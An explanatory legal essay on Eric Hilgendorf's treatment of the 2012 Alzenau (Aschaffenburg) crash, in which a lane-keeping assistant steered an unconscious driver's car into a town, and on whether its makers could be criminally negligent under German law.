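# Eric Hilgendorf on the 2012 Aschaffenburg lane-assistant crash and the manufacturer's criminal liability

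## The 2012 crash and the decision not to prosecute

Eric Hilgendorf, professor of criminal law at the University of Würzburg, gave the name "Aschaffenburg case" ("Aschaffenburger Fall") to a fatal 2012 car crash and the legal problem it poses. The crash happened in Alzenau, a small town near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. The car had a lane-keeping assistant, which steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane but leaves the driver in charge. The driver lost consciousness, the assistant steered the car back onto the road, and the car killed a young woman and her child. A prosecutor investigated and then closed the investigation. Hilgendorf has since used the crash to ask when the people who build such a system are guilty of negligence, which in law means causing foreseeable and avoidable harm by breaching a duty of care.

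### The crash and its three accounts

The fullest account is a slide from Hilgendorf's 2019 lecture at the Technical University of Munich, which the embedded-systems specialist Eva Geisberger quoted at length in *Offene Fragen im Kontext von automatisiertem Fahren und AI* (2020). As the car reached the edge of the town, the driver had a stroke and lost consciousness with his hands still on the wheel. The car moved to the right and would normally have stopped in some bushes, but the lane-keeping assistant brought it back onto the road. It continued for another 1.5 kilometres into the town and hit a young mother and her child, who died on the spot. The father was hurt but survived.

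The car travelled for roughly one to two minutes with nobody conscious at the wheel, since 1.5 kilometres takes 108 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, the usual limit in German towns, and 54 seconds at twice that speed. A lane-keeping assistant only steers, so something else presumably kept the car moving, perhaps the driver's foot on the accelerator or a cruise control. Hilgendorf's slide does not include this detail.

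Geisberger writes that driver aids such as the lane assistant filter their surroundings through cameras and other sensors, depend on standard inputs such as lane markings, and can behave only according to the model their designers defined. If that model covers the car's position between two lines but not the driver's health, the assistant cannot distinguish a man who has glanced at his phone from one who has had a stroke, and it steers the car back in both cases when it crosses a line.

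Max Tauschhuber, a research associate at Hilgendorf's research centre in Würzburg, retold the story around 2022 in the Goethe-Institut interview *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?* The name Alzenau and the year come from his account. In his version, the unconscious driver kept gripping the wheel and jerked the car to the right, and after the correction the car drove on "at high speed" and hit the two victims in the centre of town. He doesn't mention the 1.5 kilometres or the father. In a third version, one sentence in the Universität Würzburg information letter *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), the child is a son.

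Most of these differences are typical of a story that has been retold often, but two matter. The first is why the car moved to the right. If it merely drifted, the lane assistant did its ordinary job. But if the driver's arms pulled the wheel over, the assistant worked against a steering input from the person nominally in charge, and an engineer would have to ask why it did not give way. Tauschhuber comes close to the second reading when he says that the car did not follow the driver's "command", a word he puts in quotation marks.

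The two accounts also differ on whether the technology failed. The Würzburg letter lists the crash with the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in Arizona in March 2018, reportedly through a software fault, and the robot that killed a worker at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant in 2015. It then raises the question of who is to blame when technology fails. On Hilgendorf's slide, the assistant worked as its builders intended, detecting that the car was leaving its lane and returning it. His version is harder for a lawyer because no part malfunctioned, and it is also more detailed.

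None of the three accounts cites a newspaper story, police report or case file from 2012, and no such record seems to be public. The public account of the crash rests on Hilgendorf and his circle, since Geisberger took her facts from him, Tauschhuber works for him, and the letter comes from his university. This is no reason to think the crash was invented, but it leaves some legally important details without an independent check, above all the bushes. The claim that the assistant caused two deaths depends on what the car would have done without it. Tauschhuber says that "likely" nothing would have happened if the car had gone into the bushes, but no published reconstruction of the accident supports that estimate. The accounts also do not give the make of the car, its speed in figures or what happened to the driver.

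### How the crash became a teaching case

Hilgendorf published a book on the criminal liability of manufacturers in 1993, 19 years before the crash. His chair at Würzburg covers criminal law and procedure, legal theory and information law, and he heads the university's research centre for robot law, RobotRecht. He also sat on the federal government's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, according to *Autos verklagen?* (Gelowicz, 2018), an article in a car-industry magazine. He told Gelowicz that "accidents are unavoidable", which fairly sums up his attitude to the case.

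Hilgendorf did not immediately make the crash his standard example. His lecture slides *Automatisiertes Fahren als juristische Herausforderung*, dated January 2016, went through the legal problems of automated driving without mentioning it (Hilgendorf, 2016). Under criminal responsibility, he listed negligent injury and negligent homicide, and he identified the core problem as deciding when someone breaches a duty of care. The duty of care is the precautions the law expects of a careful person in the same role, and nobody had settled what those were for a car maker.

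Two years later, in 2018, he connected the question to a case in a four-page article with "Aschaffenburger Fall" in its title, published in *Deutsche Richterzeitung* (volume 96, pages 66 to 69). The journal suits the subject because its readers are German judges and prosecutors, who would have to decide whether to charge an engineer and whether to convict. His 2019 Munich lecture, given in English, was titled "Legal Framework for AI in Europe".

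Hilgendorf also discussed the case in an article for readers in Taiwan, written after Germany reformed its road traffic law in 2017. He called it an important pioneering case and drew from it the lesson that technology is never completely safe, so anyone who wants to use it must accept some risk, provided that manufacturers do everything they reasonably can to keep that risk low. He described limiting manufacturers' criminal liability through transparent rules as probably the most important practical legal problem of the day, which suggests that he was at least as interested in the limits of punishment as in the grounds for it.

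A steering aid from 2012 is an unusual example for a lecture on artificial intelligence. Speaking in Würzburg in January 2020, Geisberger asked whether the European Union's broad definition of AI was meant to include every control system ever embedded in a machine. The label makes little difference to criminal law. The assistant acted on the steering and two people died, and the question of which person should answer for it would be the same if the device were purely mechanical.

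### Who could be guilty

The offence at issue is negligent homicide under section 222 of the German Criminal Code, which carries up to five years in prison or a fine (Polizei NRW, 2024). The charge for the father's injuries would be negligent bodily injury, under section 229. Negligent damage to property is not a crime in Germany, so if the car had only hit an empty parked van, the car's designers could not have been criminally liable for negligently damaging the van.

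The lane assistant itself cannot be a defendant, because criminal liability presupposes human misconduct. Nor can the company that built the car, since German criminal law does not punish companies as such. The letter from Universität Würzburg explains that the authorities can fine a company under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, but only if its managers have committed an offence connected with the business. In 2019 the justice ministry was planning much heavier penalties for companies, of up to 5 or 10 per cent of average annual turnover. A prosecutor therefore has to look for particular managers, designers and programmers within the company who are personally to blame. When German lawyers discuss a manufacturer's criminal liability, they mean the liability of these people.

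Two rules protect the driver, who is the obvious first suspect. Under the first, which concerns the moment of the collision, what a person does in deep sleep or while unconscious does not count as an act in criminal law. Justament (2005) sets out this rule in a model exam answer about a driver who may have dozed off. The driver therefore committed no offence through anything his hands did to the wheel after the stroke.

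That rule alone would excuse too many people, because a driver can be negligent earlier, by setting out when he ought to know that he may black out. The second rule covers such cases and depends on foreseeability, that is, whether a careful person could have expected this kind of harm. Tauschhuber concludes that the stroke was not foreseeable, so nobody can establish any wrongdoing by the driver. Press reports collected by Deutsche Schlaganfall-Hilfe (2020), a stroke charity, show that the outcome can be different when the driver has a known illness. In one, the authorities opened criminal proceedings against a 60-year-old who took epilepsy medication and had driven into a cemetery wall, though his wife was only slightly hurt and nobody yet knew whether the illness had played a part. In another, from June 2012, a man with epilepsy received a prison sentence after a fatal crash in Hamburg.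 Tauschhuber mentions no warning signs in the Aschaffenburg driver's case. This cannot be checked without medical records, but a first stroke without warning is common enough.

Such a crash is easier to handle in civil law, because a court can order payment without finding anyone guilty. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle, roughly the person who runs it at his or her own expense, strictly liable for the harm it does, which means liable regardless of fault. The reasoning is that whoever brings a permitted hazard into public space should pay for the harm it causes, and Gelowicz notes that the same principle covers cars and nuclear power stations. The only general excuse is force majeure, an external event, which does not include a stroke at the wheel.

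Hilgendorf's 2016 slides list this strict liability alongside fault-based liability, which for the driver arises under section 18 of the same Act and under general tort law. Section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault unless he proves otherwise, which a driver who was suddenly incapacitated can do. He would then owe the family nothing under section 18, but the keeper, who may be the same man, would still owe compensation under section 7. The father could claim for his own injuries and for the maintenance his wife would have provided. Since 2017 close relatives have also been able to claim for the distress of the loss itself, but this does not apply to a death in 2012.

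The Würzburg letter argues for seeking a culprit even if the family can get money in any case, because compensation neither punishes nor prevents. On its account, companies and insurers can build expected damages into their prices, so the prospect of paying hardly deters them, and when people die there is an understandable wish to find someone criminally responsible. The point about deterrence is plausible, but the letter offers no evidence for it, and a car maker has other reasons to fear a fatal defect, such as recalls and lost sales. The point about blame is stronger as a description of what people feel than as a reason to convict, since criminal law, as Tauschhuber stresses, requires proof of personal fault each time. He expects civil law to move further towards strict liability and towards holding the manufacturer liable as automation spreads. Gless and Janal (2016), who teach law in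 Basel and Berlin, had already asked whether the traditional concepts of liability could be kept. Criminal law cannot follow civil law towards strict liability, because it has no counterpart to liability without fault.

### The prosecutor's reason

The driver was excused, and neither the machine nor the company could be prosecuted, so the only possible defendants were the people who had designed and sold the assistant. The prosecutor closed the investigation. In a sentence Geisberger quotes, the prosecutor reasoned that the principle of social adequacy alone means that a safety system does not have to be capable of exhausting every technical possibility.

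Social adequacy ("Sozialadäquanz") is the idea that conduct within the normal, accepted order of social life is not criminal wrongdoing, even if it sometimes causes harm. For example, every car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but nobody regards selling them as an offence. The prosecutor applied the same reasoning to the lane assistant. Society accepts driver aids that help in many situations but not all, so on this view selling an imperfect one is not criminal. The doctrine is closely related to permitted risk, on which Hilgendorf bases his own answer.

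If social adequacy alone settles the matter, a prosecutor need not find out what the engineers knew, what tests they ran or what a better system would have cost. Geisberger raises these issues in her slides, asking whether anyone called in experts or the supervisory authorities, checked for a design fault, or considered a recall, as the authorities would with defective brakes. She also asks whether it is for a prosecutor, the legislature or the bodies that write international safety standards to decide that a risky design is socially adequate. She gives no answers, and the public record contains none. Because the case never reached trial, no judge had to address these questions.

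Another difficulty is that the sentence, at least the part that is public, fits a system that could have done more to help and did not. The assistant in Alzenau instead steered a car that was heading into the bushes back onto a road that led into a town. A rule about unexhausted technical possibilities covers leaving a protective feature out of a car, but not selling a feature that steers an unconscious man towards other people.

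## Was the manufacturer negligent?

No court ever judged the people who made the lane assistant, but in a chapter of *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, Hilgendorf (2017) set out the argument he would use to judge them. The chapter concerns automatic collision-avoidance systems, but he extends its result to every technical product and later applied the same condition to the Aschaffenburg case. To convict anyone of negligent homicide, a court would have to find that the person's conduct caused the deaths, that such harm was foreseeable and that the person breached a duty of care.

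### Causation and the bushes

German criminal courts count an act as a cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. If the car would otherwise have stopped in the bushes, the assistant's correction was a cause of the deaths, and so was the decision to sell the assistant. A death can have several causes, and the stroke was also a cause of these.

This test is so wide that it covers almost everybody, including whoever sold the driver his fuel. In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a Würzburg dissertation that Hilgendorf supervised, Kızılırmak (2025) therefore concludes that section 222 of the Criminal Code must be read as requiring people to take the care a situation requires to avoid causing deaths, not simply as "do not cause the death of another".

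The Alzenau case might not have met even the wide test. The published accounts suggest that the car would probably have stopped, but a criminal court must give the defendant the benefit of any reasonable doubt. If an expert had testified that the car could have broken through the bushes and rolled into the town, the charge would have failed on causation alone.

The argument about the bushes also covers only what would have happened in a car without the assistant. A charge of negligence requires a comparison with a car whose assistant was carefully designed. If every design available at the time would also have steered the car back, then only leaving the assistant out, not designing it with more care, would have saved the mother and child.

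The prosecutor treats the case as one of a missing safety feature. This matters legally because an omission is punishable only under additional conditions. In his 2017 chapter, Hilgendorf rejects a similar argument by some lawyers, that a car which drives straight into people has merely omitted to swerve. He answers that a marksman could usually have aimed to one side too, yet nobody calls his shot an omission. By the same reasoning, selling a device that steers a car back towards a town is an act, whatever else the device might have done.

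### Foreseeability and hindsight

Whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the deaths depends on how one describes them. No designer could have predicted that a man would have a stroke at the edge of Alzenau, and that his car would head for some bushes and then hit a mother and child 1.5 kilometres further on. In the most general terms, a car with the assistant was bound to kill somebody sooner or later, but the same is true of every part of every car. A more useful description, between these two, is that the assistant keeps an unconscious driver on the road and the car hits someone.

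German courts use something close to this middle description. According to Kızılırmak, they generally require only that the final outcome was foreseeable, not each step leading to it, unless the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it even with due care. Kızılırmak adds a test of whether the harm is typical of the danger. In Kızılırmak's example, a zoo director can expect an escaped tiger to attack a few passers-by but not to cause a plague. A collision is a typical harm from a device that steers a car. Drivers sometimes lose consciousness, and a moving car with nobody in control is likely to hit something, so on this approach the deaths in Alzenau were probably foreseeable.

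The middle description comes from people who already know about the crash, so it may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. The letter from Universität Würzburg, which names no author, warns against this bias and adds that even severe injuries do not justify assigning blame too strictly where the fault in the conduct itself was slight. Kızılırmak gives the example of robot vacuum cleaners, which can catch a person's hair. Everyone in the industry now knows this, but before 2015 it may have been unreasonable to expect a programmer to think of it. A court that judged the programmer by today's knowledge would in effect impose strict liability.

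Unlike the vacuum cleaner, a lane-keeping assistant is designed to act when a driver has stopped steering properly, which weakens the manufacturer's case. An engineer listing the reasons why drivers stop steering would think of sleep and illness fairly quickly. It was harder to foresee that the correction would make matters worse, because on a road with oncoming traffic or trees, an unconscious driver is often better off in his lane than out of it. An engineer could have thought of a stroke and still reasonably concluded that the assistant would help. The best evidence would be a hazard analysis written before the crash, but if one exists, it is not public.

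Hilgendorf describes the foreseeable harm differently for users and manufacturers. He argues that the user of a car with a collision-avoidance system is not negligent, because the user cannot foresee the concrete accident in which the system will intervene. For manufacturers, he accepts that it is statistically almost certain that somebody will be harmed, and denies only that they intend it, since they do not know when, where or to whom it will happen. This apparent inconsistency is defensible because a driver who starts one car faces a tiny chance of a fatal intervention, while a company that sells several hundred thousand cars can expect a few. A manufacturer can therefore rarely argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so its liability for negligence depends almost entirely on whether it breached its duty of care.

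### The limit of the duty of care

If foreseeable deaths were enough for negligence, nobody could legally build cars. The doctrine of permitted risk prevents this. Hilgendorf attributes its first thorough analysis to the criminal lawyer Karl Binding, who wrote in 1919 that the more indispensable an action is, the greater the risk a person may take in performing it. Hilgendorf keeps Binding's limit that the law allows only as much risk as the action requires.

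Hilgendorf therefore holds that a risk is permitted only if the manufacturer has taken every measure to avoid harm that current technology allows and that can reasonably be expected. He adds that the manufacturer must keep monitoring and improving the product after sale. Any risk beyond what the social benefit strictly requires "remains blameworthy", and he thinks that whether a risk is necessary can in principle be checked empirically. His standard comparison is with seat belts and airbags, which occasionally injure or kill people, though nobody prosecutes their makers as long as they build them as safely as current technology allows.

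The doctrine of permitted risk excuses the manufacturer's conduct but does not make the death lawful. A person endangered by such a risk does not have to tolerate it and may get out of the way or defend herself. The vehicle's keeper also remains liable under civil law.

The difficult word in the condition is "reasonably". Hilgendorf explains in a footnote that a manufacturer need not spend so much that it could endanger its competitiveness or its existence. This is generous to manufacturers, since almost any cost that competitors avoid hurts competitiveness a little. Read literally, the exception would remove much of the duty. Universität Würzburg offers a better standard: what a careful manufacturer would have decided after weighing the risks against the cost of more safety, with the effort required increasing with the importance of what is at stake.

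Kızılırmak takes a stricter approach, adapting a scheme by the legal scholar Schömig that grades the duty of care by the likely damage, its probability and the social usefulness of the activity. Possible death counts as large damage, which makes the risk high even when the probability is low. For a socially useful activity with a high risk, the scheme requires increased care up to the limit of what is technically possible, whereas Hilgendorf requires only what is reasonable. If a lane-keeping assistant belongs in that category, its makers would have had to do more under this scheme than under Hilgendorf's condition. But the categories are so coarse that nearly every part of a car would fall into the same one, since brakes, tyres and headlights also have a low probability of causing death.

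### Twenty lives saved and one lost

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose 500,000 cars have a lane-keeping assistant that prevents 20 deaths a year and causes one, because it sometimes keeps an unconscious driver's car on the road. Suppose also that engineers could have chosen between several designs.

| Design (all figures invented) | Deaths prevented per year | Deaths caused per year | Net lives saved per year |
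|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant as sold | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Assistant with a cheap fix | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Assistant with a fix that often switches it off | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Compared with no assistant, the assistant as sold saves a net 19 lives a year, which is an excellent reason to allow lane-keeping assistants. But if the cheap fix was available, this benefit does not excuse the manufacturer, just as saving 20 patients does not excuse a surgeon for carelessly killing the next one. With the fix, the same 20 people would have lived and so would the 21st. The risk to her was therefore not necessary for the benefit, and Hilgendorf's condition is not met.

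Whether a fix counts as "available" then depends on its cost. If it costs 10 euros a car, fixing the whole fleet costs 5 million euros. That prevents ten deaths over ten years of use, at a cost of 500,000 euros per life saved, which few judges would call unreasonable. At 20,000 euros a car, the total is 10 billion euros, or a billion per life saved, and courts would be unlikely to demand it. Hilgendorf gives no figure for the cost at which a fix becomes unreasonable.

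The last row is the hardest case. That fix would save the one victim, but three others would die because the assistant would often be off when drivers needed it. Preventing the one death would therefore mean saving fewer people overall, so on Hilgendorf's test the manufacturer may sell the version that saves 19.

Another rule in his chapter supports the opposite conclusion, however. For cars that must choose whom to hit, Hilgendorf argues that nobody may program them to endanger the lives of people who were not at risk in order to save others. The mother in Alzenau was in no danger until the assistant turned the car away from the bushes. The obvious reply is that a lane-keeping assistant does not select victims, and that when engineers design it, every road user has some chance of being saved by it and some chance of being killed. This reply seems right if the engineers know only statistics,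 but less convincing if they know that the assistant mainly benefits people inside the car and mainly endangers people outside it.

The public record does not contain these numbers for the real assistant. The case against its makers depends on whether a reasonable fix existed when they sold the car (the third row of the table).

### Where permitted risk belongs

German lawyers examine an offence in three steps: whether the conduct fits the statutory definition, whether it was unlawful, and whether the person was to blame. They disagree about where permitted risk belongs in this scheme, and Kızılırmak reports that they agree only that it rules out criminal liability.

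Hilgendorf shares the prevailing view that permitted risk belongs within negligence, where it limits the duty of care. An engineer who takes only permitted risks has not breached that duty, so there is no negligent act to justify or excuse. Others place permitted risk in the doctrine of objective imputation, under which a result counts as a person's doing only if that person created a legally disapproved risk. The two views seldom lead to different verdicts in negligence cases, but the second can also cover intentional offences.

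An older view treats permitted risk as a justification, like self-defence. Kızılırmak sets out the objections that the person threatened by a justified risk would have to tolerate it, and that it is illogical to hold that somebody both breached a duty of care and acted within a permitted risk. The criminal lawyer Manfred Maiwald went further and argued that permitted risk is only a collective name for risky acts that the law allows for separate reasons, and not an independent principle. Kızılırmak leaves the theoretical question open and follows the prevailing view for practical purposes.

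Hilgendorf also disagrees with Armin Engländer, a criminal lawyer who in 2016 opposed using permitted risk for collision-avoidance systems. For Engländer, a risk is permitted only if the action is generally useful and the harm cannot be prevented in the individual case. He argued that the second condition is not met because different programming could very easily have prevented the harm. Hilgendorf replies that Engländer raises this objection against the user of the car, who cannot reprogram anything, and that Engländer later grants manufacturers a permitted risk under certain conditions.

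This is an effective reply to Engländer's text, but his underlying point still has some force against the assistant's makers. When an airbag kills someone, the cause is often an unlucky combination of forces, whereas the assistant in Alzenau followed a rule that somebody had written. But a rule is easy to change only if the system has the information to apply a better one, and a lane-keeping assistant that cannot tell whether the driver is conscious may not have it.

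### Why social adequacy is a different argument

The prosecutor relied on social adequacy rather than permitted risk. Hans Welzel, who developed the theory of social adequacy, described permitted risk in 1939 as a special case of it, and lawyers still often mention the two together. A standard example of social adequacy is the New Year's gift to a postman, which would otherwise look like an improper benefit to an official. The gift is acceptable because it is normal, regardless of whether the giver took every reasonable precaution.

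Kızılırmak, following Maiwald, distinguishes permitted risk from social adequacy by function. Permitted risk means that a risky action is allowed under certain conditions, while social adequacy supplies the social reasons for allowing it. On this reading, the prosecutor gave a reason for tolerating imperfect driver aids but not the conditions for allowing them. Society may well accept lane-keeping assistants in general, but that does not mean it accepts one whose makers overlooked a cheap fix.

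Social adequacy also suits old practices better than new ones, because it rests on what a community has come to accept over time. By 2012, driving had been accepted for a century but steering assistants for only a few years, and most people who walked along a road in Alzenau had probably never heard of them. Critics also find the concept too vague, since it offers no objective way to tell a tolerable custom from an abuse.

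Kızılırmak's book, which describes the driver's stroke as a heart attack, allows a more charitable reading of the prosecutor's decision. According to the book, the prosecutor reasoned that one could not expect every safety measure in every vehicle. That comes close to saying that it was not reasonable to require more, which is in substance an argument from permitted risk. It would have been a good reason to close the case if the prosecutor had first established which measures were possible and what they cost.

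### Who may decide for bystanders

The question of who may declare a risky design acceptable is more basic than the choice of doctrine. Geisberger raises it especially for technology that endangers uninvolved people in public space, and asks who has to expect what, when and where. The driver in Alzenau had at least chosen his car, unlike the mother and child who died. After their deaths, a prosecutor decided that the risk had been acceptable.

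Geisberger worries about private standards bodies as much as about prosecutors. Her example is a document on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken down, as in Alzenau. When she spoke in January 2020, it was only a publicly available specification, which she describes as an agreement among its authors. She also quotes a 2019 paper in which eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, state that a small risk of crashes will remain and that people have long accepted such risks, as with airbags and new medicines. She calls these comparisons absurd, because nobody can extrapolate statistically from known situations to unknown ones.

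Her criticism also applies to Hilgendorf, who uses the airbag comparison too. The comparison is weak for bystanders, since an airbag mainly endangers the people in the car and a medicine the patient who takes it. In the same chapter, he makes a better comparison to powerful engines and metal car bodies, which kill pedestrians who never agreed to them, though the companies that build them are not negligent. Kızılırmak concedes part of Geisberger's point by arguing, with the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck, that the permitted risk should be minimal where a system endangers entirely uninvolved people.

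The best reply to Geisberger is that the legislature and the courts can each decide part of the question. Kızılırmak leaves the political decision about which activities society will allow to the legislature, and has the courts decide whether a particular manufacturer took enough care. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted a similar division for nuclear power in 1978. Parliament had allowed the plants, and the court held that citizens must bear the residual risk as a socially adequate burden, but only where harmful events were practically impossible by the standards of current science and technology.

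Hilgendorf treats compliance with technical rules as evidence of care but not proof, because the rules may be outdated or not fit the case. Official approval does not settle the matter either. Hohenleitner (2024), in *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortung der Hersteller automatisierter und autonomer Fahrzeuge*, a Munich dissertation supervised by Engländer, likewise holds that statements by public authorities do not exonerate a manufacturer.

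Hilgendorf also agrees with Geisberger in part. He writes that a democratic state has to settle through public debate which risks are acceptable, based on how large and likely the harm is, whether it is reversible and how far it can be prevented. He admits that people's attitudes to risk often come from habit and prejudice, and that judges share these attitudes. After the Alzenau crash, he proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the inspection bodies that test German cars, in which a public authority under democratic supervision would approve risky algorithms before they reach the market. This would give bystanders some representation before they are exposed to the risk.

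Hilgendorf wanted no new rules for criminal law itself. In January 2019 he chaired a working group at the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag (2019), the annual traffic-law conference in Goslar. The group recommended using existing criminal law to resolve the new questions raised by highly and fully automated driving, and saw no need for a special criminal law. Judges are therefore largely left to work out what a careful manufacturer must do, and they can do so only in cases that prosecutors bring to court.

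## What a safer design would have required, before and after the first death

Hilgendorf considers a risk permissible only if the manufacturer has done everything reasonable to avoid harm. Whether the manufacturer met that condition in the Alzenau crash depends on what engineers could have built by 2012.

### Questions about the design

Geisberger asked why the assistant could take the car into the town without braking, whether it should have switched itself off in a built-up area, and why it became active at all. She also asked who had approved it and whether its makers had analysed and tested its failure cases, as makers of medical devices, aircraft and trains do.

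Only the question about approval has a public answer, and it is a general one. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approves driver aids one function at a time, but a lane-keeping assistant that is harmless on its own may be dangerous when combined with cruise control and an unconscious driver. Geisberger therefore asks who outside the company checks how the functions behave together, and whether the inspection bodies have the knowledge and standards to do so.

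Her point about built-up areas is weaker than it first appears, and braking would have helped far more than switching the assistant off. The correction happened at the entrance to the town, so an assistant that switched off at the town sign might still have steered the car away from the bushes. If the assistant had switched off a little later, the car would have drifted among houses and pavements with nobody in control, and might have hit a wall or a different pedestrian.

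### The airbag judgment

How much the law could require of a manufacturer depends on what safety technology was ready to build. The clearest German standard comes from a civil case decided by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court in civil and criminal matters, *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off by mistake. According to the driver, he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and the airbags injured his carotid artery, which led to a stroke. An expert explained that ultrasonic sensors around the car could have confirmed a real impact before the airbags fired. The appeal court rejected the claim because it considered such systems elaborate, expensive and not the state of the art.

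On 16 June 2009 the BGH overturned that ruling and sent the case back. It held that a manufacturer must take the reasonable safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible when the product goes on sale. Matching the rest of the industry is no defence, because a whole industry can lag behind what is technically possible. But a manufacturer need not adopt a safer alternative until it is ready for series production, which excludes designs that exist only on paper or are still being tested.

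Whether a safety measure is reasonable depends on production costs, how well the altered product would sell, and the ratio of cost to benefit. The court expects more where lives are at stake than where only property is. If no available design removes the danger, the manufacturer must consider whether it may sell the product at all. This standard is stricter than Hilgendorf's footnote about competitiveness, because a company that does what its competitors do can still fall short.

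Criminal law may require less of a manufacturer than civil law. Universität Würzburg explains that the duties largely match, but that civil courts can set a higher standard because they only shift financial losses, which companies can insure against. Punishment is the state's harshest instrument, and programming errors are almost unavoidable in complex software. A manufacturer that met the BGH's standard should therefore not be criminally liable, and one that narrowly missed it may owe compensation without anyone having committed a crime.

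The letter does not specify how much lower the criminal standard should be. When the danger is death, that difference may matter less than the stricter proof a criminal court requires.

### What engineers knew about unconscious drivers

Drivers who lose consciousness are a small but well-known cause of road deaths. In *Gestaltung eines Notfallassistenzsystems bei medizinisch bedingter Fahrunfähigkeit*, written around 2012, Mirwaldt, Bartels and other engineers from Volkswagen, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Dresden put the share of fatal crashes in Germany with medical causes at 4 per cent or more. Germany had about 3,600 road deaths in 2012, so this suggests about 140 deaths a year.

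Volkswagen's accident researchers extrapolated the figure. The engineers thought the true share was probably higher, because doctors do not autopsy everyone who dies in a crash, and heart attacks and fainting often go undetected. Strokes account for only part of that share. They cite a Japanese study of 34 crashes in which autopsies found heart disease caused by poor blood supply in 22 drivers and disease of the brain's blood vessels in five.

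*Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012) is better evidence of foreseeability. The Federal Highway Research Institute published this report in January 2012. In a part dated March 2011, the Volkswagen engineer Arne Bartels specified an emergency-stop assistant, which detects an incapacitated driver and halts the car. He listed stroke among the possible causes of incapacity, along with insulin shock, epileptic seizures, fainting and heart attacks. At least one large car maker had therefore considered a stroke at the wheel before the year of the crash. The make of the Alzenau car is not public, so this doesn't show what the designers of its assistant had considered, but they could hardly claim that the risk was unknown in their industry.

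Bartels's system would have taken over the steering and braked moderately to a stop, on the hard shoulder if traffic allowed. It would then have unlocked the doors and called for help. He wrote the specification as a fictional example for lawyers to analyse, although BMW was researching a similar function. Both were meant for motorways. Bartels's version would have become passive as soon as the car left the motorway, so it would probably have done nothing in Alzenau.

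The engineers also had to solve several problems. Contactless heartbeat sensors worked poorly when the driver moved or wore thick clothing, or when the light was poor. UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment, allowed brief steering corrections at any speed but continuous automatic steering only up to about 12 km/h, though manufacturers could apply for an exemption for new technology. A driver must also be able to override the system, but Mirwaldt and colleagues noticed that an unconscious driver may do so accidentally by slumping against the wheel or onto the brake pedal.

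The BGH's standard did not require the makers of the Alzenau car to fit a full emergency-stop assistant, because such systems were still being researched.

### A simpler fix

Simpler designs may have been within reach. Volkswagen, Daimler and Lexus already sold systems that monitored a driver's attention or recommended a break. A lane-keeping assistant could have used such a signal, or it could have detected that the driver had not steered since its last correction, sounded an alarm and then braked gently. A sensor that only checked for hands on the wheel would have failed because this driver's hands were still on it.

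The mother and child were 1,500 metres away when the assistant made its correction, so the car could have stopped in time even if the assistant had reacted slowly. If it had waited 30 seconds and then braked fairly gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped after about 465 metres at 50 km/h, or about 1,030 metres at 100 km/h.

This calculation assumes that the assistant could operate the brakes, which was realistic in a car with adaptive cruise control, a system that automatically keeps its distance from the car in front. It also leaves out the risk of false alarms, since a car that brakes when the driver is holding the wheel still on a straight road may cause a rear-end collision. An expert witness should have told the prosecutor whether any supplier had such a design ready for series production when the Alzenau car went on sale.

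There was a respectable argument for demanding less. Gasser and colleagues concluded that, if the airbag judgment applied to driver aids, a system under the driver's constant supervision would need far fewer safeguards than one that drives alone, because the driver can correct its mistakes. Courts already expected drivers to supervise such aids. In a 2007 case that Geisberger cites, the Munich district court ruled against a man who had reversed a hired car into a barrier after its parking sensor gave no warning, holding that he should have looked for himself.

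That reasoning works only while the driver is conscious. In Alzenau, the stroke both caused the assistant to intervene and incapacitated the only person who could have corrected it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they do not normally count a safeguard if the event that makes it necessary also disables it.

In *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a later report for the same institute, Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues treat a stopping function as an extra in cars with driver aids. They consider it necessary only in cars that let the driver stop paying attention, where it offsets a danger that automation has created. But that reason also applies to Alzenau, where the assistant itself kept an unconscious man's car on the road. They also found that engineers still had much to learn about how quickly a system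 can recognise a medical emergency and when a driver should be able to override the system.

### Today's rules

EU Regulation 2019/2144 has since made an emergency lane-keeping system compulsory in every car newly registered from July 2024. Its steering correction has to work only from about 70 km/h, which is above the usual speed limit in towns. Under the current version of UN Regulation 79, a corrective steering system must also sound an alarm if it intervenes twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer during the intervention.

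An alarm may wake a driver who has fallen asleep, but not one who has had a stroke. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, therefore requires assistants that continuously control both steering and speed to stop the car if the driver does not react to a series of warnings. This rule does not cover a simple lane-keeping assistant like the one in Alzenau, and its manufacturer may choose whether to add a stopping function. No court could apply these rules to a car from 2012, but they make it harder to argue today that stopping for an unresponsive driver is technically impossible.

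### The same crash a second time

Imagine an invented variant of the case in which another driver has a stroke in a car of the same model, eighteen months after the crash in Alzenau. The assistant steers the car back onto the road, and the car kills a cyclist. The manufacturer's safety department has had a report on the first crash for more than a year, but nobody has changed anything.

Foreseeability is easy to prove for the second crash because the managers already knew about the first. A court judging the first crash had to guard against hindsight. The managers also had a duty to act on what they knew. Hilgendorf extends the manufacturer's duty of care to cars already on the road, which lawyers call the product monitoring duty. Universität Würzburg describes this duty as something manufacturers owe in return for not being punished for dangers that nobody yet knew about.

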